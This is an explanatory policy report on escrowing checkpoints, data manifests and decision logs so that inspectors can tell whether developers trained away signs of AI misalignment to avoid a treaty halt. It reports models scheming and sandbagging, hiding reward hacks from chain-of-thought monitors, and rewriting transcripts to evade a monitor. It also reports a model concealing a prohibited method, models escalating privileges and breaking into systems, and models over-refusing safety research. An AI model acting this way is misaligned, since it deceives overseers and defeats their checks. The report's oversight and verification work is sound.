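# Checkpoint escrow and training-record audits for detecting training against halt triggers

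## Why a halt rule makes training records matter

Checkpoint escrow is a proposed method for verifying how a company trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer would give an international body copies of the model saved at intervals during training, lists of the training data, and logs of the run to hold. Inspectors could examine them if a dispute arose. The method is meant to accompany a possible international agreement that would halt the training of the most advanced ("frontier") models once a model showed signs of misalignment, such as deception or power-seeking. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Because training changes behaviour, a developer facing a halt could keep training the model until the signs disappeared, whether or not the misalignment did too.

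### How developers train a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

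Fine-tuning comes next and takes two main forms. Developers can train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs. It can only reward what it detects, so a model can earn reward by fooling it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, mentions a case at Anthropic where a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it.

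Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This helps them with hard problems and gives inspectors something to read. Much of what follows depends on how far inspectors can trust the chain of thought.

During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint lets them recover from a crash, or go back and take the run in a different direction if something went wrong. Anyone who holds a checkpoint can run the model as it stood at that moment and ask it new questions. To resume training from the same point, they also need the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next.

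### The halt trigger and the incentive it creates

A halt trigger is a finding about a model that, under an agreement, obliges developers to stop training. The evidence for it, called trigger evidence, could be something the model did, something it wrote in its chain of thought, or a signal researchers measured inside the network.

Nobody has settled the wording of a trigger. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lets an international body pause a run over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which leaves nearly everything to the body's judgement. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on the oversight of frontier models, has a more specific definition, although meeting it does not trigger a halt. Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes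 a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion is sensible for incident reporting, but in a halt rule it would discard the results of deception tests, which are the evidence inspectors can most easily reproduce.

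However the rule is worded, a halt would cost the developer a great deal of money, far more than further fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. A halt would tie up that money in an unfinished model while chips and staff sat idle. If the agreement stopped only the developer that reported the problem, its competitors would also pull ahead.

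Trigger evidence can disappear even when a developer acts in good faith. Developers normally alternate between fine-tuning a model and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. If one of the tests measures deception, this routine will push the score down by whatever route is easiest. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), an essay from an organisation that tests AI models for deception, describes how this happens gradually. A developer sees ugly reasoning in the chain of thought and adds training data with nicer reasoning. Each repair may be reasonable, but after enough of them the process becomes hard to distinguish from directly training the model to hide what it thinks. Training against the trigger means training that makes trigger evidence disappear in this way, without removing the misalignment the evidence pointed to.

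Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters has 1,000 checkpoints from its training run. One test puts the model in situations where it could gain by lying to its overseers, and counts how often it lies. The model lies in 20% of the situations at checkpoint 700, but in 1% from checkpoint 710 until the end of the run. A rate of 20% would trigger the halt, and a rate of 1% would not.

Chance can't explain a fall like that. If the test has 500 situations, the model lied in about 100 of them at checkpoint 700 and in about 5 at checkpoint 710. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is the square root of (0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the drop is about ten times as large. So something in the training changed the model. The score would be 1% whether the developer repaired a faulty grader that had been rewarding lies, the model learned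 to recognise the test, or the model went on scheming but stopped writing it down.

### Why testing the final model may fail

An inspector who sees only checkpoint 1,000 finds a model that lies 1% of the time and has no reason to ask about checkpoint 700. Not seeing the earlier checkpoint does harm only if a misaligned model could pass careful testing at the end of training, so the need for training records depends on whether one could.

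Apollo Research approach it through scheming, by which they mean that an AI covertly pursues misaligned goals and deliberately conceals its intentions or abilities from its developers. They restrict the argument to models that hold fairly stable goals from one conversation to the next, and they care mainly about goals ambitious enough to lead to a loss of human control. On their account a scheming model escapes detection only if it meets two conditions together:

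- It is competently covert. It chooses well when to misbehave, and does nothing glaringly misaligned while its developers have effective oversight of its actions.
- Its cognition is obfuscated. Its developers do not understand its reasoning well enough to form good hypotheses about what it would have done in other circumstances. The model need not have obscured its reasoning on purpose, since training can have that effect too, or the reasoning may have been hard to read all along.

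If either condition fails, testers can detect the scheming. A clumsy schemer will eventually do something that exposes it, even if its reasoning is unreadable, and a careful one with readable reasoning reveals its plans in its chain of thought. Only a model that is careful and has unreadable reasoning evades testers, and the best chance of detecting it may be at an earlier checkpoint, when it was still clumsy or its reasoning was still readable.

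Charnock and colleagues collect several findings on how close current models are to meeting both conditions. OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than its predecessor at completing tasks without a chain of thought and at controlling what its chain of thought contains. When prompted, it can also underperform on tests in ways that escape even monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance. This shows ability but not inclination, because the researchers asked for the behaviour. A case at Anthropic is closer to the worry, because the company's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", even though the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's real systems during internal testing.

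Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. During the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a model that can recognise tests and deceive could look benign under evaluation and behave differently once deployed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* states that its results depend on reading and trusting the chain of thought, and that the field is unprepared for models that have opaque reasoning and notice when they are being tested or trained.

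*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives the most direct demonstration that a warning sign can disappear while the problem remains. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security holes, which is known to make models misbehave well outside programming. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, as a developer might when trying to repair such a model. Under the standard test, misaligned answers fell almost to zero. But when the researchers added instructions that made the prompt look like a coding task, as in the original bad data, the model still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions. The researchers planted the misalignment themselves, misaligned answers were infrequent even with the coding instructions, and nothing suggests that the model was planning anything. Still, the result shows that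 a developer who has no intention of cheating can easily get a clean score from a model that remains misaligned.

Apollo Research think it likely that intermediate checkpoints will reveal what the final one hides, but they are very uncertain, and they note that nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge outside the laboratory. A model might also learn to scheme in a way that no test could detect at any stage, in which case old checkpoints would be no better than new ones. A halt rule still strengthens Apollo's case. They worry mainly about developers who have no commercial reason to look for hidden scheming and whose alignment teams are short of time. A halt rule would give developers a strong reason not to find it, and pressure to remove the visible signs favours models that are covert and opaque.

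Honest developers also have an interest in training records. Suppose the developer in the example really did repair a faulty grader after checkpoint 700. It cannot prove this to a suspicious rival or government with only the final model, because a repaired model and a well-disguised one have the same score.

### The proposal and its legal basis

Under the proposal, developers would deposit the training record as the run proceeds, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. The record consists of the checkpoints, a data manifest (an itemised, ordered list of the training data), the code and settings, the reward functions, the rollouts, and a decision log (a dated record of what developers saw during training and what they changed in response). An international body would hold the deposit in escrow and could open it only under agreed conditions. If a question arose, inspectors would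 run their tests on the old checkpoints, find where the trigger evidence faded, and examine the training done at that point. Charnock and colleagues name this pattern, a worrying tendency that rises and then falls dramatically, as something for evaluators to look for in a developer's records. Apollo Research proposes assessments that would cover checkpoints, training data and developers' decisions.

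No law in force and no published treaty draft appears to require such a deposit. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest, but it has developers hand over checkpoints only on request. The scheme therefore combines separate proposals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the records and transcripts of large training runs among the things treaty inspectors could examine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them.

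National and state laws require much less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and finds four duties common to all of them: to adopt a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to mitigate them. None of these duties involves handing over a training record. The closest these texts came to a halt rule was a duty to be able to shut a model down, in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York dropped that duty. According to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), New York requires developers to keep their written safety protocols, with records of every revision, for as long as the model is deployed and five years more. But these documents describe the company's safety policy, and they stay with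 the company.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would add a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer complies with its own published safety framework. Congress has been slow with AI legislation in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Some companies have let outsiders in voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with the research group Redwood Research, six days at OpenAI that summer. The first visit tested how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and the second investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Charnock et al.), but neither audited a training run.

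### Four questions for a deposited record

Suppose the developer in the example has deposited everything the scheme requires, and inspectors have noticed the fall between checkpoints 700 and 710. The inspectors still have to establish four things before they can accuse or clear anyone.

The developer may have falsified the record by editing the manifest after the event or by replacing checkpoint 700 with an altered copy that never scored 20%. Inspectors need a way to confirm that the files are the ones that existed at the time, and that the listed data and settings really produce each checkpoint from the one before it.

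Even if every file in the deposit is genuine, records of the training that mattered may be missing. For example, the developer might have fine-tuned the model briefly on other computers and carried the result back into the main run.

A training manifest may not show whether the developer trained against the trigger. Suppose the manifest for those ten checkpoints lists rollouts from a repaired coding task and 2,000 written examples of candid, well-mannered reasoning. The examples could equally be meant to make the model honest or to make its chain of thought look honest, and their text might be the same in either case.

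Inspectors also have to determine whether that training caused the change. The 2,000 examples may look damning but have had no effect, because the repaired coding task might have brought the score down to 1% without them. To check, inspectors have to estimate what the model would have done at checkpoint 710 if the developer had left the examples out.

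## Which training counts as training against the trigger

Inspectors can use old checkpoints to show that the evidence that would trigger a halt has disappeared, but not to tell whether the misalignment has also disappeared. If they could measure misalignment directly, they would not need the training record. An agreement therefore has to define training against the trigger by what the developer did, because the record contains data, reward functions and decisions.

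Take again the model whose score on a deception test fell from 20% to 1% between checkpoints 700 and 710. At least five kinds of training could account for the fall:

- The developer trained the model on the test itself, by putting the 500 test situations, or close copies of them, into the training data with honest answers attached.
- The developer penalised the visible sign. A grading model read the chain of thought and took away reward whenever it mentioned misleading an overseer.
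- The developer changed the training over and over, ran the test after each change, and kept the first version that passed.
- The developer removed the cause, by repairing the coding grader that had been rewarding lies.
- The developer exposed the sign to the reward by accident. A bug passed the chain of thought to a grader that should have seen only the final answer, and nobody noticed.

An agreement should encourage developers to remove the cause, but training on the test makes the test result worthless. The other three are harder to classify, and developers have published some evidence on each.

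### Training on the test and penalising the sign

A model trained on a test may learn to do well on that test alone, so that its score no longer reflects how it behaves in comparable situations. Anthropic calls this Goodharting in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it announced in April 2026. To avoid it, the company filters public test sets out of its training data by searching for canary strings, unique snippets of text that test authors put in their files for this purpose. It also states that it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment tests for training.

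An agreement would have to say how closely a training example can resemble the trigger test before it counts as training against the trigger. If the test tempts the model to lie to an auditor about a budget, a training example about lying to a manager over a deadline could be a disguised copy of the test or ordinary honesty training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) warns that even loosely similar examples might make a model better at recognising tests, for instance if developers generate the examples and the tests by the same process and neither looks like real use.

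Penalizing the visible sign can affect much more than one test score. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that reasoning models often say outright that they plan to cheat ("Let's hack"). It also reported that models can learn to hide this intent and keep cheating when their chain of thought is strongly supervised.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that satisfy the grader without doing the task properly, had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that are associated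 with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model's reasoning had become more misleading. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the hack-like features, there were 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned about 80 and did not mention 46, roughly four times as many unmentioned shortcuts as at the start. An inspector who only counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

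Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording. That seems right, although it rests on one pair of small runs. The comparison does not explain why hack-like solutions became more common, since reinforcement learning with an exploitable grader rewards them whether or not anyone penalises the reasoning.

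Google could still count the silent shortcuts because they were visible in the solutions. Deception may leave nothing comparable to count. The chain of thought can be the only evidence that a false statement was a lie rather than a mistake, and inspectors lose that evidence once a model stops writing its intentions there.

### Accidental exposure

Anthropic made a similar mistake while training Mythos Preview, a frontier model. Each reinforcement learning environment pairs a task with code that scores the model's attempt, and in some environments a technical error gave that code access to the model's chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of training episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

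Anthropic doesn't say how long the error lasted, but Redwood Research infers from the other two models that it went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood also counts two other incidents. In one, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the other, which involved the older Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have been clear about whether it wanted to keep chains of thought away from the reward.

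Redwood's criticism is mainly about procedure. They argue that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the 8% error, and that this should have taken a few hours. If the error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of including no affected episodes. For the smaller error, which has a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 would include an exposed episode only about 1% of the time, and an auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. Redwood also credit Anthropic for disclosing the problem, and they do not treat it as typical of the company's safety work, because Anthropic's case for the model's safety does not rely heavily on the chain of thought.

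Anthropic considers the risk that training spoiled its alignment tests to be low. It is unsure how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but finds it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, asks a model to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic does not attribute the rise to the error, and a more capable model might have improved anyway.

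Exposing the chain of thought to reward code does no harm if the reward doesn't depend on it, as when a program only checks whether a spreadsheet adds up. But Anthropic notes that in some cases the chains of thought also reached preference models, which score a response by how much people would like it, and these could easily give lower scores to reasoning that looks bad.

OpenAI then found the same fault in its own training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found graded chains of thought in runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of OpenAI's Instant and mini models. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. OpenAI kept its policy against grading chains of thought.

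Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, but it describes how a general measure of monitorability could miss the specific loss that matters for a halt trigger. The grader at fault scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalized only those mentions, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million (the review mistakenly says 150). Frontier reinforcement learning is so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The review calls such suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

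An accident can spoil trigger evidence as thoroughly as a deliberate training penalty, so inspectors should distrust a clean chain of thought in either case. But whether to punish the developer depends on proof of intent.

### Reasonable repairs that add up

Repeated repair is the hardest of the five to define, because no single step has to be wrong. When reward hacking becomes severe during a run, a developer can fix the exploitable grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, or add training data intended to overwrite the bad behaviour. Apollo Research treats the whole series of responses as a second optimisation process on top of the one that adjusts the weights. If the developer repairs runs this way often enough, it selects for models that show no warning signs, even in evidence that it never trains on directly.

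Suppose a change to the training leaves the misalignment unchanged but has a 10% chance of making the model pass the deception test, because fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour in ways nobody can fully predict. If the developer tries 20 such changes and their results are independent, the chance that the model passes after at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The training record would show 20 sensible attempts to make the model more honest, none of which used a test item.

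An Anthropic experiment shows how much repeated feedback can help in evading a monitor, although it changed transcripts rather than the model. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would miss them. A single attempt lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still scored high enough to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of five attempts each and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it brought about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically adversarial for its own training, since it does not train against the monitor. A developer that reruns a deception test after every change gets the same kind of feedback, but much less of it.

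Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows which kinds of pressure are acceptable. It would like a high-level measure of how much pressure went into a model, which developers could report to one another. I think a simple count of changes would not be enough, because repairing twenty broken graders is very different from rewriting one honesty dataset twenty times.

### Telling a repair from a cover-up

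The best sign of a real repair is that the developer can explain why the behaviour arose and fix the cause without training on anything that resembles the test. Anthropic, for example, reports that its models too often refused to help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to make AI agents behave safely, which led the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They confirmed that these features caused refusals, then corrected the imbalance without adding any training data about safety research. If refusals fall after such a change, the model is very unlikely to have memorised the right answers.

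Finding and addressing the causes of a behaviour is slow. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedies for blackmail by AI agents. It has left some other behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it had not investigated their causes well enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a misaligned trait more common, which could eventually make causes easier to find.

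Anthropic also tries to limit what the model can learn from the company's own tests. It keeps its outer layer of monitoring and audits out of training. When that layer reveals a problem, staff build a simple separate test that recreates it and try remedies against that test, using training data from a third source. This is much better than tuning against the audit directly, but the insulation is imperfect because the audit results still determine which problems get a remedy, and problems the audit misses get none.

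The distinction can be hard to draw in practice, as the development of Mythos Preview shows. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task, and in rare cases hid what they had done. Once, the model obtained an answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company adjusted the training at several points with such behaviour in mind, and that it found no clear cover-ups in the final version. An inspector with the checkpoints would see deception at one point in the run and none at the end, as in the invented example.

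Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It added environments that penalise behaviours such as privilege escalation, where a model gives itself access it should not have. It built them without checking them against its evaluations, and made them unlike the settings where the problems had appeared. The environments also gave no reward for completing the task, so a model had nothing to gain from breaking the rules more discreetly. The weak point is Anthropic's diagnosis that an important root cause was a lack of coverage, meaning that earlier training had not dealt with these situations. Almost any behaviour that a developer wants to train away would fit that description.

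### Three candidate rules

An agreement could ban any use of trigger evidence in training, keep some tests secret from developers, or require developers to disclose every use of the evidence. The table shows how each rule applies to the five kinds of training.

| Kind of training | Ban on any use | Secret tests | Disclosure of every use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | Forbids it | Allow it, but it should help little on the secret tests | Allows it if the developer declares it |
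| Penalising the visible sign | Forbids it | Allow it, and the model may pass | Allows it if the developer declares it |
| Repeated changes until the test passes | Forbids it, though each change may look innocent | Allow it, but often reveal a narrow fix | Allows it, but shows how many changes there were |
| Removing the cause | Wrongly forbids it if trigger evidence led to the cause | Allow it | Allows it |
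| Accidental exposure | Forbids it, though nobody chose it | Allow it, and the model may pass | Misses it until the developer finds the error |

The ban would harm honest developers most. In the example, the developer found the faulty coding grader by asking why its model was lying. If trigger evidence may not influence training at all, the developer cannot repair the grader, and a halt could never lead to a better model. Developers would also have a reason to avoid running deception tests, because the results could put their later training in violation of the ban.

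Some suppression would still escape the ban. Redwood Research points out that training on a model's outputs can spill over into its chain of thought, and that a model trained on text from its predecessors can inherit their habits of concealment. Anthropic reports that such inheritance may have happened with Mythos Preview, whose early training included transcripts from older models. That line of models goes back to ones that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

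A narrower ban looks more workable. It would prohibit using test items, chains of thought or measurements of internal signals in the reward or to select training data, but let developers investigate what the evidence points to. Anthropic's stated practice is close to this, but the company lists one exception besides the 8% error. It used filters that could read the chain of thought to screen some transcripts from earlier models before fine-tuning on them. That screening would breach the narrower ban, whether or not it did any harm. The ban would also let a developer keep changing the training until the model passed the test.

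Secret tests, written by the international body and never shown to developers, would help there. A model tuned to a known test would often fail them, though one that had learned to conceal its intentions in general might pass. The model could also realise that it is being tested, even if its developer has never seen the items. Using a new method that reads the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Secret tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If the body announces only pass or fail but lets a developer try again 20 times, the 88% calculation applies to the secret test too. And a developer that is told only that its model failed has little information to help it find the cause.

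If the agreement required only disclosure, a developer could train on the deception test, declare it and still comply. The agreement would therefore have to add consequences, such as voiding the test result when a developer declares such training. Developers can also declare only what they know about their own training, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not have declared exposures they had not discovered. The great advantage of a disclosure rule is that it would produce the information Apollo thinks researchers need before they can agree on how much pressure is too much.

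Combining the rules would offset some of their faults. An agreement could adopt the narrower ban, require a dated entry in the decision log for every other use of trigger evidence, and have the international body confirm important results with secret tests. A developer that found an accidental exposure would report it and could no longer cite the affected reasoning as evidence of good behaviour, but would not be treated as having cheated. Without an allowance like this, developers would have a strong reason to keep quiet about errors like those Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish.

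This combination would clear the repaired coding grader, provided the developer had logged how it found the fault. It would not settle whether the 2,000 written examples of candid reasoning count. They contain no test items, and no grader read the model's own chain of thought, so they fall outside even the narrower ban. The developer could truthfully declare them as honesty training, but they might still have taught the model to stop writing down its intentions.

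## What would be deposited, and when

Whether adding those 2,000 examples of candid reasoning counts as training against the trigger depends on what the developer knew at checkpoint 700 and why it added them. The deposit has to preserve evidence of both, as well as the model itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "training transcript" that a developer would give to a verifier, containing the data, settings and checkpoints. That transcript was meant to establish which data produced a model, so the record for a halt rule also has to include evidence of the developer's reasons.

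### What each item is for

Without the weights from checkpoint 700, inspectors would have only the developer's word that the model ever lied in 20% of the test situations. The weights let inspectors rerun the deception test, or run a better one invented years later. The other items in the record can't replace the weights, because they only help explain the change and don't let inspectors observe it.

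*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, adds the optimizer state to each checkpoint if the training algorithm keeps one. Without it, a rerun from checkpoint 700 diverges from the developer's checkpoint 710, even if the developer was honest.

The ordered data manifest shows which examples the model trained on between two checkpoints. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, Berghoff (2020) gives each training item a number and a hash, then lists the numbers used between each checkpoint and the next. An unordered list would show inspectors that the 2,000 examples entered the run, but not that they entered just before the score fell. The developer also has to keep the items' text, since nobody can read an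 example from its hash.

The code and settings determine how the data affects the model. The same 2,000 examples might barely change it at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and change it substantially at a high one. A penalty on suspicious reasoning could take two lines of code. Berghoff's list covers the architecture, the loss function, the optimisation method and its settings. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol in which a committee checks a provider's training run, adds the learning-rate schedule and the numerical precision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking that the code has the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. This check would rule out a program that just writes the desired weights to disk without training.

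Training software also uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and choose words in rollouts. It generates them from a starting number called a seed. If the developer does not keep the seeds, a rerun will differ from the original even when the developer has been honest, so a dishonest developer can blame any mismatch on chance.

For reinforcement learning, inspectors need the environments, which show what tasks the model faced and whether it could gain by lying. They also need the reward functions, so they can distinguish a fix to a coding grader from a new penalty on suspicious reasoning. When the grader is itself a model, the developer also has to deposit the weights of the version that did the grading. Shavit warns that training is hard to make repeatable, especially with learned reward models of this kind.

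The rollouts and their scores show what the model did during training and which behaviour earned reward. Apollo Research point out that testing a checkpoint cannot show this. A model that schemes in a test is much more worrying if it also schemed in training and earned reward for it. Inspectors need each component of the score, because a total of 0.8 could be 1.0 for working code minus 0.2 for reasoning that mentioned deception. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging the full rollout with every reward component.

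The developer also has to keep the rollouts it discarded. Apollo Research notes that nobody can interpret rollouts properly without knowing whether the developer filters out bad ones or gives them a low reward. A developer could suppress suspicious reasoning by filtering out every rollout that contains it, and no penalty would appear in the scores.

Inspectors could rerun the trigger test themselves, so the developer's results matter mainly as evidence of what it knew. A complete set also shows how many times the developer changed the training before the model passed.

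The decision log connects the results to the training. Apollo Research would have developers log each time they branch a run or add a dataset partway through, and say what prompted the change, such as an instability or a failed evaluation. Without the log, the developer would have no recorded reason for the 2,000 examples and could supply one after inspectors start asking.

The log also has to cover the branches the developer abandoned, which a record designed for science can leave out. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has scientists post a full plan of each training run they want verified, and its ledger keeps rejected attempts as well as accepted ones. But scientists may experiment off the ledger as much as they like beforehand, and the framework does not verify how they arrived at a plan. A developer subject to a halt rule could try changes off the ledger until the model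 passed the deception test, then post only the last one.

### Hash commitments and hash trees

The developer could edit any of these files later, so it deposits a short fingerprint of each one, called a hash, early on. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

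Depositing a hash therefore commits the developer to one version of the file without revealing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two properties a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that the developer cannot later produce a different file that matches it, and hiding, so that it leaks nothing about the contents. A plain hash does not hide contents that are easy to guess. If the developer deposits the hash of a test score, for example, anyone could hash the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The developer avoids this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and revealing that number when it opens the commitment.

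A training record has too many files for the body to track one by one, so the developer combines their hashes into a tree. The example below has four data files, A to D, and uses invented four-character hashes to keep it readable.

1. The developer hashes each file and gets 7c1e, a90b, 52f4 and e3d8.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, which gives 1b66. It does the same with C and D and gets c07a.
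3. It joins 1b66 and c07a and hashes them to get 94df, called the root. It deposits only the root.

Months later the developer replaces one incriminating example in file C. When inspectors rebuild the tree from the files, they get different values on the path from C to the root.

| Part of the tree | At deposit | After the change to C |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| File B | a90b | a90b |
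| File C | 52f4 | d815 |
| File D | e3d8 | e3d8 |
| A and B joined | 1b66 | 1b66 |
| C and D joined | c07a | 2ee9 |
| Root | 94df | 60b3 |

The new root does not match the deposited one, so inspectors know something has changed. If they also hold the intermediate hashes, they can trace the mismatch to file C.

The tree also lets inspectors check one file without seeing the others. To show that the original C belongs to the deposit, the developer hands over C and two hashes, e3d8 and 1b66. The inspector hashes C, hashes the result together with e3d8 to get c07a, then hashes that together with 1b66 to get 94df. In a manifest of a billion items, the same proof takes about 30 hashes.

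A decision log grows day by day, so a hash chain suits it better than a hash tree. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind, where each entry holds the step number, the documents used, the test metrics and a commitment to the weights. If only the developer holds the chain, it can rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it. Once it gives a hash to somebody else, it can't change that entry or any earlier one without detection. Berghoff adds that the developer should digitally sign the root, which also stops it from later denying that it made the deposit.

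If a file matches its deposited hash, inspectors know that it has not changed since the deposit, but not that the developer trained on it. The developer could commit to a manifest of innocent documents, train on other data instead or as well, and still pass every hash check. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that checking its ledger does not verify that anyone executed the training correctly. Berghoff similarly points out that a genuine training file may still be full of harmful examples. To connect the files to the model, inspectors have to rerun some of the training.

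### Who should hold the files

The international body could hold full copies of everything, encrypted copies, or only the hashes.

Inspectors who hold full copies can start work whenever the agreement allows. They may still want the developer's help to rerun training, which Choi and colleagues note requires hardware that can reproduce the original run. But any developer or government would be reluctant to give an unprotected frontier model to an institution that others could infiltrate.

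The developer encrypts the files before depositing them and divides the key among several parties. Cryptographers can split a key into five shares so that any three of them open the files and any two reveal nothing. The body, the developer's government, a rival government and two neutral states might hold one share each. The developer's allies must never hold three shares, because they could then block every inspection.

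An encrypted model looks just like random bytes, so the developer could upload junk in place of checkpoint 700, and nobody else would know until the key-holders opened it. Occasional test openings could easily miss the junk. If 10 of the 1,000 checkpoints are junk and the key-holders open one at random each month, they have only about an 11% chance of finding any junk in a year. The agreement would have to treat a file that does not open as one the developer destroyed.

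Depositing only hashes is the easiest option for developers to accept. In Shavit's design, the developer reports hashes and later brings the files to a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, runs the inspectors' checks and reports whether the files passed. The developer must keep the files safe until then. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the tools that need an early start because they would take years to develop. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre and assume that its operator will store the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires.

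| Form of deposit | If the developer refuses access | If the developer destroys its files | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | Inspectors use the body's copies | The deposit survives | One theft could expose everything |
| Encrypted copies with a shared key | Inspectors proceed if enough key-holders agree | The deposit survives | Junk looks genuine until someone opens it |
| Hashes only | Inspectors have nothing to examine | The evidence is lost | The developer controls the evidence |

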